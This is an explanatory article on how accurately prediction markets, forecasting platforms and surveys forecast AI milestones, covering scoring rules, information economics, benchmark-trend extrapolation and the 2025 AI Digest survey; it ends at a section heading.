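# How well prediction markets forecast AI milestones, and how much that depends on public information

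## What prediction markets are and how their accuracy is scored

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The event may be an election result, an interest rate cut, a football score or the release of a new AI model. Because the payout depends on whether the event happens, people read the contract's price as the event's probability. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the idea behind these markets to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any central planner could. In 2007, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars signed a statement supporting prediction markets.

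People now quote odds of this kind for AI milestones, such as a system passing a given test by a certain date. People disagree about how far to trust those odds, and about whether they are accurate only when there is already plenty of public evidence. Much of the disagreement depends on what people trade, if anything, and how analysts score the forecasts.

### How a contract works

Suppose a contract pays $1 if any AI system scores above 80% on a certain benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by 31 December, and nothing otherwise. It trades at 30 cents. Ruth thinks the chance is 45%, which makes a contract worth 45 cents to her on average. She buys because she expects to gain 15 cents on each one. Tom thinks the chance is 20%. He can take the other side, which costs 70 cents and pays $1 if no system does so. That is worth 80 cents to him on average, so he expects to gain 10 cents. Only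 someone who puts the chance at about 30% has no reason to trade, and in this sense the price is a probability.

Ruth's buying also raises the price. Suppose other traders have standing offers on the exchange to sell 200 contracts at 30 cents, 300 at 32 and 500 at 35. She takes the cheapest first, so after she buys 500 contracts the best remaining offer is 35 cents. She keeps buying until the price reaches 45 cents or her money runs out. Anyone who thinks the new price is too high can sell and push it back down. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, says such markets resist manipulation because traders can profit by betting against a wrong price. A bookmaker sets its own odds, whereas an exchange price comes from competing bids and offers. US regulators now rely on this distinction, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between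 Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”*.

A contract's price only approximates the probability of an event. Buyers usually offer slightly less than sellers ask, so analysts take the midpoint. Small traders tend to overpay for long shots. Money held in a contract until it settles can't earn a return elsewhere, which can distort prices on distant events. Prices are also less informative when liquidity, the amount people can trade without moving the price far, is low. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, one large bet on the exchange Polymarket raised María Corina Machado's chance of winning from 4% to 73%. She won, so the bet had improved the forecast, but for those hours the market's probability was largely one person's opinion.

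Every contract also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it settles. Polymarket ran a contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and its rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026 US forces bombed the country and captured its president, but the contract settled as No. A trader who foresaw the raid could therefore have lost money by buying Yes, because a price is a forecast of whether the written rule will be met and only indirectly a forecast about the world. At Kalshi, the other large exchange, a staff member decides how a contract settles, while on Polymarket the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on it. Disputed settlements are a persistent complaint about both. Contracts on AI milestones need especially careful rules, because terms like "human-level" and "best model"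 have no definite meaning until a test is specified.

### Markets, platforms, tournaments and surveys

People trade for real money on Kalshi, which US federal regulators oversee, and on Polymarket, which developed offshore and runs on cryptocurrency. Manifold is a play-money market where trading works in much the same way, but with points that have little or no cash value, and users can write their own questions.

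Metaculus is a forecasting platform, meaning it collects and combines stated probabilities without any trading. Its community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On an exchange, a trader who is very sure can buy more and move the price further, but in a median a very sure forecaster counts about as much as anyone else who forecast that day. Metaculus also computes the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushes the result towards 0 or 100% to offset a tendency to be too cautious. INFER, a smaller platform, was built to serve US policymakers.

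Tournaments and surveys are one-off exercises. In a tournament, the organisers set a list of questions, take forecasts over some months and rank people by accuracy. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran well-known early tournaments, from which researchers picked out the superforecasters, generalists with high accuracy. In a survey, a group of people, often AI researchers, give their estimates once, and frequently nobody scores them.

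Most of the AI forecasting record that people cite comes from forecasting platforms and from one-off tournaments and surveys, where nobody trades. Headlines about what "prediction markets" expected of AI are often based on the median forecast from Metaculus, one of these platforms.

There are few real-money markets on AI. Writing in Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company went through all the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. He found dozens on AI, with $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. That sum has probably grown since, but a single football game, Dallas against the New York Giants, drew $113 million on Kalshi in September 2026, according to Ramsey and Gouker's *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (2026).

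The industry around those few contracts is now very large. In October 2026 traders exchanged contracts with a face value of $123.6 billion, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to a count by a16z crypto, an arm of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that invests in the field. Traders paid $22.7 billion in cash for these contracts, and open interest, the money still staked on unsettled contracts, was $3.1 billion. All three figures come from Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), a machine-written summary.

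The gap between face value and cash comes mostly from cheap contracts. Ramsey and Gouker warn that a contract that would pay $1 adds a whole dollar to the volume even if it costs a fraction of a cent. Kalshi sells many of these as parlays, or "combos", which pay only if several outcomes all happen. Tupikova reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (2026) that on one record Saturday in September, long-shot parlays supplied 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion of volume on stakes of only $4.1 million.

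Most trading on prediction markets is on sport. Kalshi handled 80.5% of the industry's trading in one week of late September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). Chernikova's *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (2026) reports that sports contracts and combos made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume at face value in the 30 days before 20 November, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Polymarket's trading is more mixed. Astral Codex Ten put sport at 37% of Polymarket's monthly volume in January 2026, though Asterisk estimates that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80%. Trading outside sport on the two exchanges still reached $3.6 billion in one week of the summer, according to a16z crypto's *Charts*. But a record monthly total is almost no guide to how much money stands behind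 a price on AI.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the log score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check it, an analyst takes all the events to which a forecaster gave 70%, counts how many happened, and repeats this for the other percentages. Suppose Ruth gave 70% to ten events and 20% to ten others. If seven of the first ten happened and two of the second ten, her record is perfectly calibrated. The three events in the first group that didn't happen don't count against her, because giving ten events a 70% chance means expecting about three of them not to happen.

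The Brier score for a question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Tom gives 80%, 30% and 60% to three events and only the first happens, his scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, an average of 0.163. Staff at Metaculus note that perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

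A little algebra shows what the score measures. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when q equals p, so a forecaster does best by stating what she believes. The term p(1 − p) remains no matter how good she is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. An excellent forecaster with hard questions can therefore score worse than a mediocre one with easy questions, which is why Lu cautions that Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. This problem affects comparisons between forecasts about AI and forecasts about geopolitics.

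The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If Tom gives an event 80% and it happens, he scores ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it fails to happen, he had given 20% to the actual outcome and scores ln 0.2 = −1.61. Closer to zero is better (some sites flip the sign). The two scores part company over confident errors:

| Probability given to an event that then fails to happen | Brier score | Log score |
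|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast probability from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the Brier score but lowers the log score by 2.3. At 100%, the log score's penalty is infinite.

Many AI questions ask for a date or a quantity, so the forecaster assigns probabilities across a range of answers. Metaculus scores these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats every point on the scale as a yes/no question ("will the answer be at or below this?") and averages the Brier scores. The choice of score can change which forecaster looks better. On Metaculus's AI questions of this type, the site's two combined forecasts were roughly level on the continuous ranked probability score, but the community prediction did better on the log score. Metaculus staff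 blame overconfidence, saying the crowd was too sure of itself on the worst questions and the adjustment towards extremes made that worse.

### What a good score can hide

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events are more likely. Suppose 100 companies each promise a product by the end of the year, and 20 will deliver. Ruth knows this base rate and gives every company a 20% chance. She is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help an investor choose between the companies. Tom studies each company. He gives 80% to 20 companies, of which 16 deliver, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 deliver. He is also calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.07, which is better than Ruth's 0.16. Ruth's score is still better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time, even though she only repeated the base rate. When most questions end in No, the base rate is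 therefore a fairer benchmark than 50%.

One event also can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If she gives something a 10% chance and it happens, she may have misjudged it, or it may be the one time in ten that she expected. Even ten events are weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% ten times will see exactly seven of the events happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. Metaculus staff ran the same kind of test on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI. They simulated the outcomes assuming the community prediction was perfectly calibrated, and in nearly a quarter of the runs the prediction scored worse than it had in reality. The 64 questions could therefore neither establish good calibration nor rule it out. The simulation also treated the questions as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide, since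 one strong model can settle several AI questions at once.

A single event can still favour one forecaster over another. If Tom gave the event a 40% chance, Ruth gave it 1%, and it happens, that is evidence for Tom's way of judging such things over Ruth's by a factor of 40, though it does not prove that 40% was the right probability.

Lead time, the time between a forecast and the event or deadline it concerns, can change a score more than skill does. Suppose a question stays open for 300 days, the forecast stands at 10% for the first 290 and at 95% for the last ten, and the event happens. Scored on the final day, the forecast gets an excellent 0.0025. Metaculus's AI analysis instead averages the score over the whole time a question is open, which gives the same forecast a very poor 0.78. Analysts also use different lead times. Asterisk took prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, while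 the forecasts in Lu's study came 38 days before resolution on average. Counting back from settlement can be misleading, because the settlement date may not be known in advance. If a contract on something happening "by December" pays out in June, its price "30 days before" is a price from May, when nobody knew it would settle in June.

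## The view that markets are accurate where evidence is public

On this view, the evidence available to users limits how accurate a market or forecasting platform can be. The odds will be good for events people can see coming, but little better than a guess based on past frequencies when an organisation prepares the event in secret. Those who hold the view often cite the forecasts before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, and forecasts of AI results that arrived with little warning as a failure. The best argument for the view comes from economists' work on how prices come to reflect what traders know.

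### How knowledge gets into a price

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is a case against central planning, not a paper about forecasting. Hayek wrote that the knowledge an economy needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that won't last. No planner could collect all of this in time, but prices can pass on much of what people need to know. If a source of tin fails, the few people who know about it bid the price up. Other users of tin then use less because it is more expensive, without needing to know why it has become scarce. The prices of substitutes rise as well.

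A prediction market uses the same mechanism to estimate a probability. Suppose one trader has seen tanks on railway wagons near her town, another follows the cost of insuring ships, and a third reads a defence ministry's contracts. Each buys a little, and together they move the price further than any one of their observations would justify. Anyone can then read the price without knowing what the three traders observed.

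Hayek's argument fits the view about public evidence imperfectly. He was writing about knowledge that particular people have and others lack, whereas public information is available to anyone. The two overlap in practice because nobody reads every document or looks at every satellite image, so different people notice different pieces of public evidence. Hayek also allowed that for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts might do better than a crowd. AI milestones involve both kinds of knowledge, because a forecaster needs to know some science and also whether a particular company's latest model turned out well.

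Gathering scattered evidence takes time and money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices reveal only part of what the best-informed traders know. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no information to reflect. Because prices are incomplete, informed traders can profit from what they know and cover the cost of their research.

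In their model an asset's return has two parts, θ and ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε at any price. Traders who don't pay can only watch the price, and random changes in supply prevent them from working θ out exactly. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of θ and the advantage of paying shrinks, until paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point

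1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. The left-hand side is the share of the learnable information that is missing from the price. Take n = 1, so that half of the variation in returns is learnable. If ac is 0.05, about 11% of that information is missing. If research costs four times as much, 49% is missing. Once ac passes about 0.35, research pays nobody and the price contains none of it.

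These numbers don't carry over to a yes/no contract, because the model assumes normally distributed returns, and Grossman and Stiglitz could prove their general claims only for this example. It is still plausible that, as in the model, prices become more accurate when information is cheaper and when there is more to learn.

The model also implies that trading is thin both when nearly everyone has the information, because then people agree, and when nearly nobody has it. Low volume on an AI question could therefore mean either that the answer is fairly clear or that no one has looked into it.

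### An army at a border and a training run

On this view, a market's accuracy seems to depend on three conditions. First, preparations for the event must leave evidence before it happens. Second, many people must be able to see that evidence, which makes the information easy to get and lets their mistakes offset one another. Third, someone must gain by acting on the evidence. The gain is money on an exchange and mostly reputation on a forecasting platform.

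An army massing at a border meets all three conditions. Tens of thousands of soldiers need fuel, food, field hospitals and trains. Commercial satellites photograph the camps, residents film the convoys, and foreign governments comment on both. Insurers, grain traders and people who live nearby have strong reasons to follow this. The decision to attack may stay secret until the last day, but the visible preparations are still some evidence of intent. For example, an army that isn't going to attack has less need of blood supplies at the front.

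A company training an AI model meets the conditions much less well. Outsiders may know that it has a large data centre and can see how its earlier models scored, but they can't see which model is running there or how it is doing on the tests. Staff can, but if they trade on what they know, that raises a separate issue about inside knowledge. When the company publishes a score, everyone learns it at once, and a contract on that score may settle the same day. The public therefore has strong evidence for hardly any time before the question is settled.

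### What information does to the Brier score

For a calibrated forecaster, the error term in the earlier formula is zero, so her expected Brier score on events she gives probability q is q(1 − q).

Now average over all her forecasts. Because she is calibrated, the average of q is the base rate b, the fraction of all the events that happen. The average of q² is b² plus the variance of her forecasts. Her expected score is therefore

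b − b² − Var(q) = b(1 − b) − Var(q).

The first term depends only on the events, while the variance depends on how well her evidence lets her tell them apart. Greater variance lowers (improves) her score.

Suppose 30% of the events happen. A forecaster with no information about individual cases says 30% each time, so her forecasts have no variance and she scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another forecaster uses evidence to put a quarter of the cases at 90% and the rest at 10%. The average forecast is still 30%, but the variance is ¼ × 0.6² + ¾ × 0.2² = 0.12, and the score falls to 0.09. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference between their scores comes from information.

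Meteorologists have used a general form of this since Allan Murphy published it in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives any Brier score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, so a low value is good despite the name, and a calibrated forecaster's is zero. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in different groups of forecasts lie from the base rate. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the result to every proper score, meaning any score on which forecasters do best by stating what they believe, such as the log score. Better information improves the resolution term in all of them.

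Forecasters sometimes need to be compared with a stronger benchmark than the base rate. Siegert looked at forecasts of European summer temperatures one to three months ahead, using the continuous ranked probability score, on which lower is better. The long-run record scored 0.22, a simple projection from the previous summer scored 0.18, and the recalibrated forecasts scored about 0.14. The forecasts' advantage over the projection was therefore roughly half their advantage over the long-run record. Anyone measuring how much forecasters know about a fast-moving subject such as AI should likewise compare them with a simple trend.

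### Missing information and bias

If missing information is the whole explanation for poor AI forecasts, the errors should have a particular pattern. A calibrated forecaster who loses her evidence goes back to the base rate. Her forecasts become vague, but they don't become wrong in one direction. ("Vague" here means close to the base rate, which may be far from 50%. For a kind of event that happens 3% of the time, an ignorant forecaster should say 3%.)

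A biased forecaster, by contrast, can improve her score without learning anything about the individual events. If she says 30% for events that happen 60% of the time, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33. Raising all those forecasts to 60% would lower it to 0.24. Zhu and Ebert, who write on the verification of weather forecasts, likewise say that a statistical correction can repair poor calibration but can't add resolution.

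The view can be tested by collecting the cases where forecasters said about 30% and counting how many happened. If the events are independent and the forecasts calibrated, 12 or more out of 20 would happen only about once in 200 times, so a count like that would point to bias. But AI questions are often not independent. If 20 questions all depend on whether one company has made a hidden breakthrough, and the chance of this is 30%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30% to all 20. Three times in ten, all 20 resolve Yes, and her record looks badly biased even though she was missing only one fact. Errors in the same direction over several years and about different companies are much harder to explain this way.

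There is a further possibility besides missing information and bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate the two from noise, which is variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome. They illustrate it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The outcomes look like this, with the Brier scores worked out from their set-up:

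| What the forecaster knows or believes | Her forecasts | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rules | Always 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Result of the first toss, but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Result of one real toss and one irrelevant toss, and thinks both count | 0% or 100% | 25% | 0.25 |

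The forecaster in the last row has as much real information as the one in the second row, and on average her forecasts are right. She still does worse than someone who knows only the rules, because she treats a meaningless toss as evidence. Plentiful public evidence can make forecasts worse in the same way if much of it is rumour.

Satopää and colleagues then fitted their model to the forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence between 2011 and 2015. Training people in probability, putting them in teams and picking out the most accurate each improved forecasts, mainly by reducing noise. The forecasters could all search the same public sources, and much of the better groups' advantage came from using them more consistently. This counts against the view that access to evidence explains nearly all differences in accuracy.

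The follow-up gives more support to Hayek's view that markets pool dispersed information. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of combining forecasts from the same tournaments, on yes/no questions open for up to 180 days. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by cancelling noise. Prediction markets reduced noise and bias and also drew more information from the crowd, although the market data came from only one year.

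The difference arises because averaging treats all disagreement as error. If ten people say 20% and one says 90% because she has information the others lack, the average is about 26% and the median is 20%. On an exchange, she could keep buying and push the price up. The platform medians that make up much of the AI forecasting record may therefore leave out scattered information that a market would have captured.

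### Why a jump measures surprise

A forecaster who says 40% today and expects to say 50% tomorrow should say 50% now, because she already has her reason for expecting the rise. An unbiased forecast should therefore have no predictable direction, and only news should move it. Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965) derives a version of this for market prices, showing that under his assumptions price changes are uncorrelated with earlier changes.

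An accurate price can fall simply because time passes without the event happening. If a contract pays out when something happens by a deadline, the chance starts at 30%, and the event has the same chance of happening each day until it does, then the right price halfway through is about 16% if nothing has happened yet. When there are no visible preparations, a perfect forecaster's probability falls slowly, then jumps to 100% if the event happens. On a chart, she looks complacent and then shocked, even though she made no mistake.

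Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure how much of an outcome came as a surprise by adding up the squares of every change in a forecast from the first day until the outcome is known. If the forecaster updates rationally and starts at p, the expected total is p(1 − p). In the coin game, the forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. The two totals are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

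The formula also gives a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score, because her score is the squared distance from her forecast to the outcome, which on average equals the sum of all the squared movements still to come. In the example with a 30% base rate, the total is 0.21. The evidence that sorts cases into 90% and 10% accounts for 0.12 of it, and the outcomes account for the other 0.09. Much of the movement comes early and in small steps when preparations are visible, but nearly all of it comes in one jump at the end when they are hidden. A single step from 10% to 90% has a square of 0.64, while the squares of eight ten-point steps add up to 0.08.

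One jump can't prove bad reasoning, just as one outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single forecast history is enough to reject rational updating if it moves far too much, but never if it moves very little.

Real forecasts also don't respond perfectly to news. Augenblick and Rabin tested over three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, once the researchers had filtered out very rapid fluctuations. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.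 Prices may therefore move too little after a major announcement and too much from day to day before it.

A jump in a forecast shows when information reached it, but not why people were surprised, because the information may have been available for weeks. If there was no earlier warning of an AI result, a jump after it fits the view that markets are accurate where evidence is public. The jump counts against that view if forecasters had a warning and dismissed it.

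### Whether some events are unpredictable in principle

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, ε limits how accurate forecasts could get even if everyone had all the evidence that research can uncover. Satopää and colleagues use the term aleatory uncertainty for the effect of signals that are not yet available, so the limit can change over time. Before a training run ends, nobody knows how the finished model will score. Once the company has tested it, its staff know the score but the public doesn't. An outsider's forecast may be equally vague at both times, but the second time it is vague because the company has kept the score private.

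Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasting methods, suspects that good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as possible. His study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even. Reeves and his co-authors had already tested this objection by looking only at games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's typical error in those games was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model based on win–loss records, so its advantage was still small.

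Astral Codex Ten also compares how much forecasts improved on a forecast of 50% for every question. In the sports data the markets gained 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters gained 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. On these figures, world politics looks more predictable than football, but part of the gap may come from the base rate. If 30% of questions resolve Yes, someone who forecasts 30% every time gains 0.04 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

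Both sides accept that forecasting accuracy has a limit, since some quantum events are unpredictable even in principle, but they disagree about how far present forecasters are from it. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. It also makes admittedly rough estimates of the limit, based on past advances in forecasting and in computer chess. By these estimates, when a good market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, the best possible forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. These modest gains suggest that much of the uncertainty in such questions would remain however skilled forecasters became.

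The limit on accuracy could be much higher for some questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, which someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough might be able to answer almost for certain. That seems too strong, because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet. It is also hard to check, because a forecaster's score only shows the minimum predictability of a set of events, and someone else might have done better with the same evidence.

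## The view that AI progress can be forecast from public trends

A rival explanation of the AI forecasting record is that forecasters have plenty of public information but go wrong mainly because they don't extend the trends in it. Companies publish benchmark scores with their new models, researchers post papers, and the press reports revenue and spending. One company can keep a training run secret, but several companies release models every few months, so a single hidden run matters less to a question about the best score a year from now. If this explanation is right, a curve fitted to public scores should forecast well, and forecasters should do worst where they ignore it.

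### How to extend a benchmark score

A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line for long, because it has to stop at 100%. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. Forecasters usually describe this S-shape with the logistic function

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where s is the best score so far, t is time, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The same equation can be written as

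ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bt.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. In log-odds the S-curve is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

The forecaster drops any model that scored below an earlier one. She converts the remaining scores to log-odds, fits a line, extends it to the target date and converts the result back to a percentage. Suppose the record was 10% one January and 30% the next. In log-odds these are −2.20 and −0.85, a rise of 1.35 in a year. Another rise of 1.35 gives 0.50, or 62%. The same rise gives 86% the year after and 96% the year after that, so the yearly gains are 20, 32, 24 and 10 points. Adding 20 points a year would instead give 50% where this method gives 62%, and would eventually exceed 100%.

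Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six versions of this method on 38 language models and six benchmarks, each time fitting the curve to older models and predicting the record scores set by newer ones. When they fitted scores directly against release dates, the typical error (root mean square) was 12.5 percentage points. It fell to 9.5 when they first extended the trend in the models' Elo ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers, and then used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. Elo ratings have no ceiling, and the best ones had risen in nearly a straight line. Some test periods were only two months long, however, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made a year ahead would be.

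*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to many benchmarks at once. A model's score depends, again through an S-curve, on the gap between its general capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The research institute Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index on this work. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, the index draws on over three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. Forecasters can keep extending the index's trend after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings.

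### Where the curve fails

A forecast from a fitted curve depends on progress continuing as before, and a new method can change the trend. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger initial training. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because OpenAI's o1 model gained from extra computation while answering. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a later model of the same kind, and the record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. That is an increase of 2.7 in log-odds, or two years of progress at the pace in the example above.

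FrontierMath was also hard to extrapolate because its scores were so low. A score of 1% is −4.6 in log-odds and a score of 3% is −3.5, so a few lucky answers can move the fitted line by most of a year's progress.

The forecast also depends on where the curve levels off. Suppose one problem in ten is faulty and no honest solution can pass it, so the real ceiling is 90%. A curve with that ceiling fits the two scores in the example, 10% and 30%, as exactly as the first curve does, so those scores can't show which curve is right. The new curve then forecasts 60%, 80% and 87%, while the first forecasts 62%, 86% and 96%.

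METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, faces the same problem with its "time horizon" measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of 12 leading models. It warns that the start of an S-curve looks very similar, and that without any sign of levelling off "it is essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three shapes, including a straight line, to each benchmark's record scores and chooses between them with a statistical criterion, which can only reward a good fit to past scores.

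Changing a test can also change the measured trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' time horizons on the old and new versions of METR's test. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A doubling time of six months on the old version would therefore be about five months on the new one for the same models, although an estimate from only seven models has a wide margin of error.

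Costa also disputes how much of the evidence is public. Of the 27 closed systems in his sample, 19, including every 2026 release, had no public estimate of the computation used to train them. This prevents most attempts to predict scores from computing power. Pimpale and colleagues therefore based their forecasts on release dates, an approach Costa accepts can still be useful.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

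The main evidence that people can forecast AI from public trends comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025, 11 to 13 months ahead (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Each question came with background notes and the current best figure. The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, on their mailing list and through their networks, and had 421 respondents after filtering.

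The respondents were not typical forecasters or AI researchers. Epoch AI's analysis of the results reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

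The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes and with the curves that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an expert's reference solution.

| Measure | Best figure when the survey ran | Survey median | Fitted curve, for January 2026 | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
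| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | – | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 40 points, or about 30 if it started from o3's scores. The respondents knew a good deal about how fast scores would rise.

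The fitted curves were about as accurate as the respondents on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much less accurate on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison puts the curve at a disadvantage, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models whose scores were used to fit the curve. The outcome of 1.13 is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

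### Why some medians were close and others weren't

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but a lot of that was luck. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the o3 announcement and 275 answered after it. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3 passed it before 2025 began. If the survey had closed a month earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its worst. The median forecast after the announcement was about 10 points too high, and pooling the two groups produced a median of 40%.

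The o3 results may also explain why the SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high. Some respondents reasoned from a record of about 72%, but o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey counted only the first. Under the survey's rule, the record was still 70% in May 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, contains a similar error. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario started from 72% and predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

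Faulty problems might also have held the score down. Epoch AI doubts this because it estimates that only 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and because at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point. Its argument depends on the accuracy of the estimated error rate.

Cybench is the best evidence for the claim that forecasters go wrong by ignoring trends. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons and found that some had called the benchmark hard without extending the trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. But the fitted curve gave only 66%, so respondents who followed it would still have been 16 points too low.

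An outdated starting figure probably caused more of the error. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median forecast implied a rise of 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given 71%, cutting the error by nearly half.

Many respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, which is close to perfect calibration, but there were only five outcomes.

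### One survey of one group in one year

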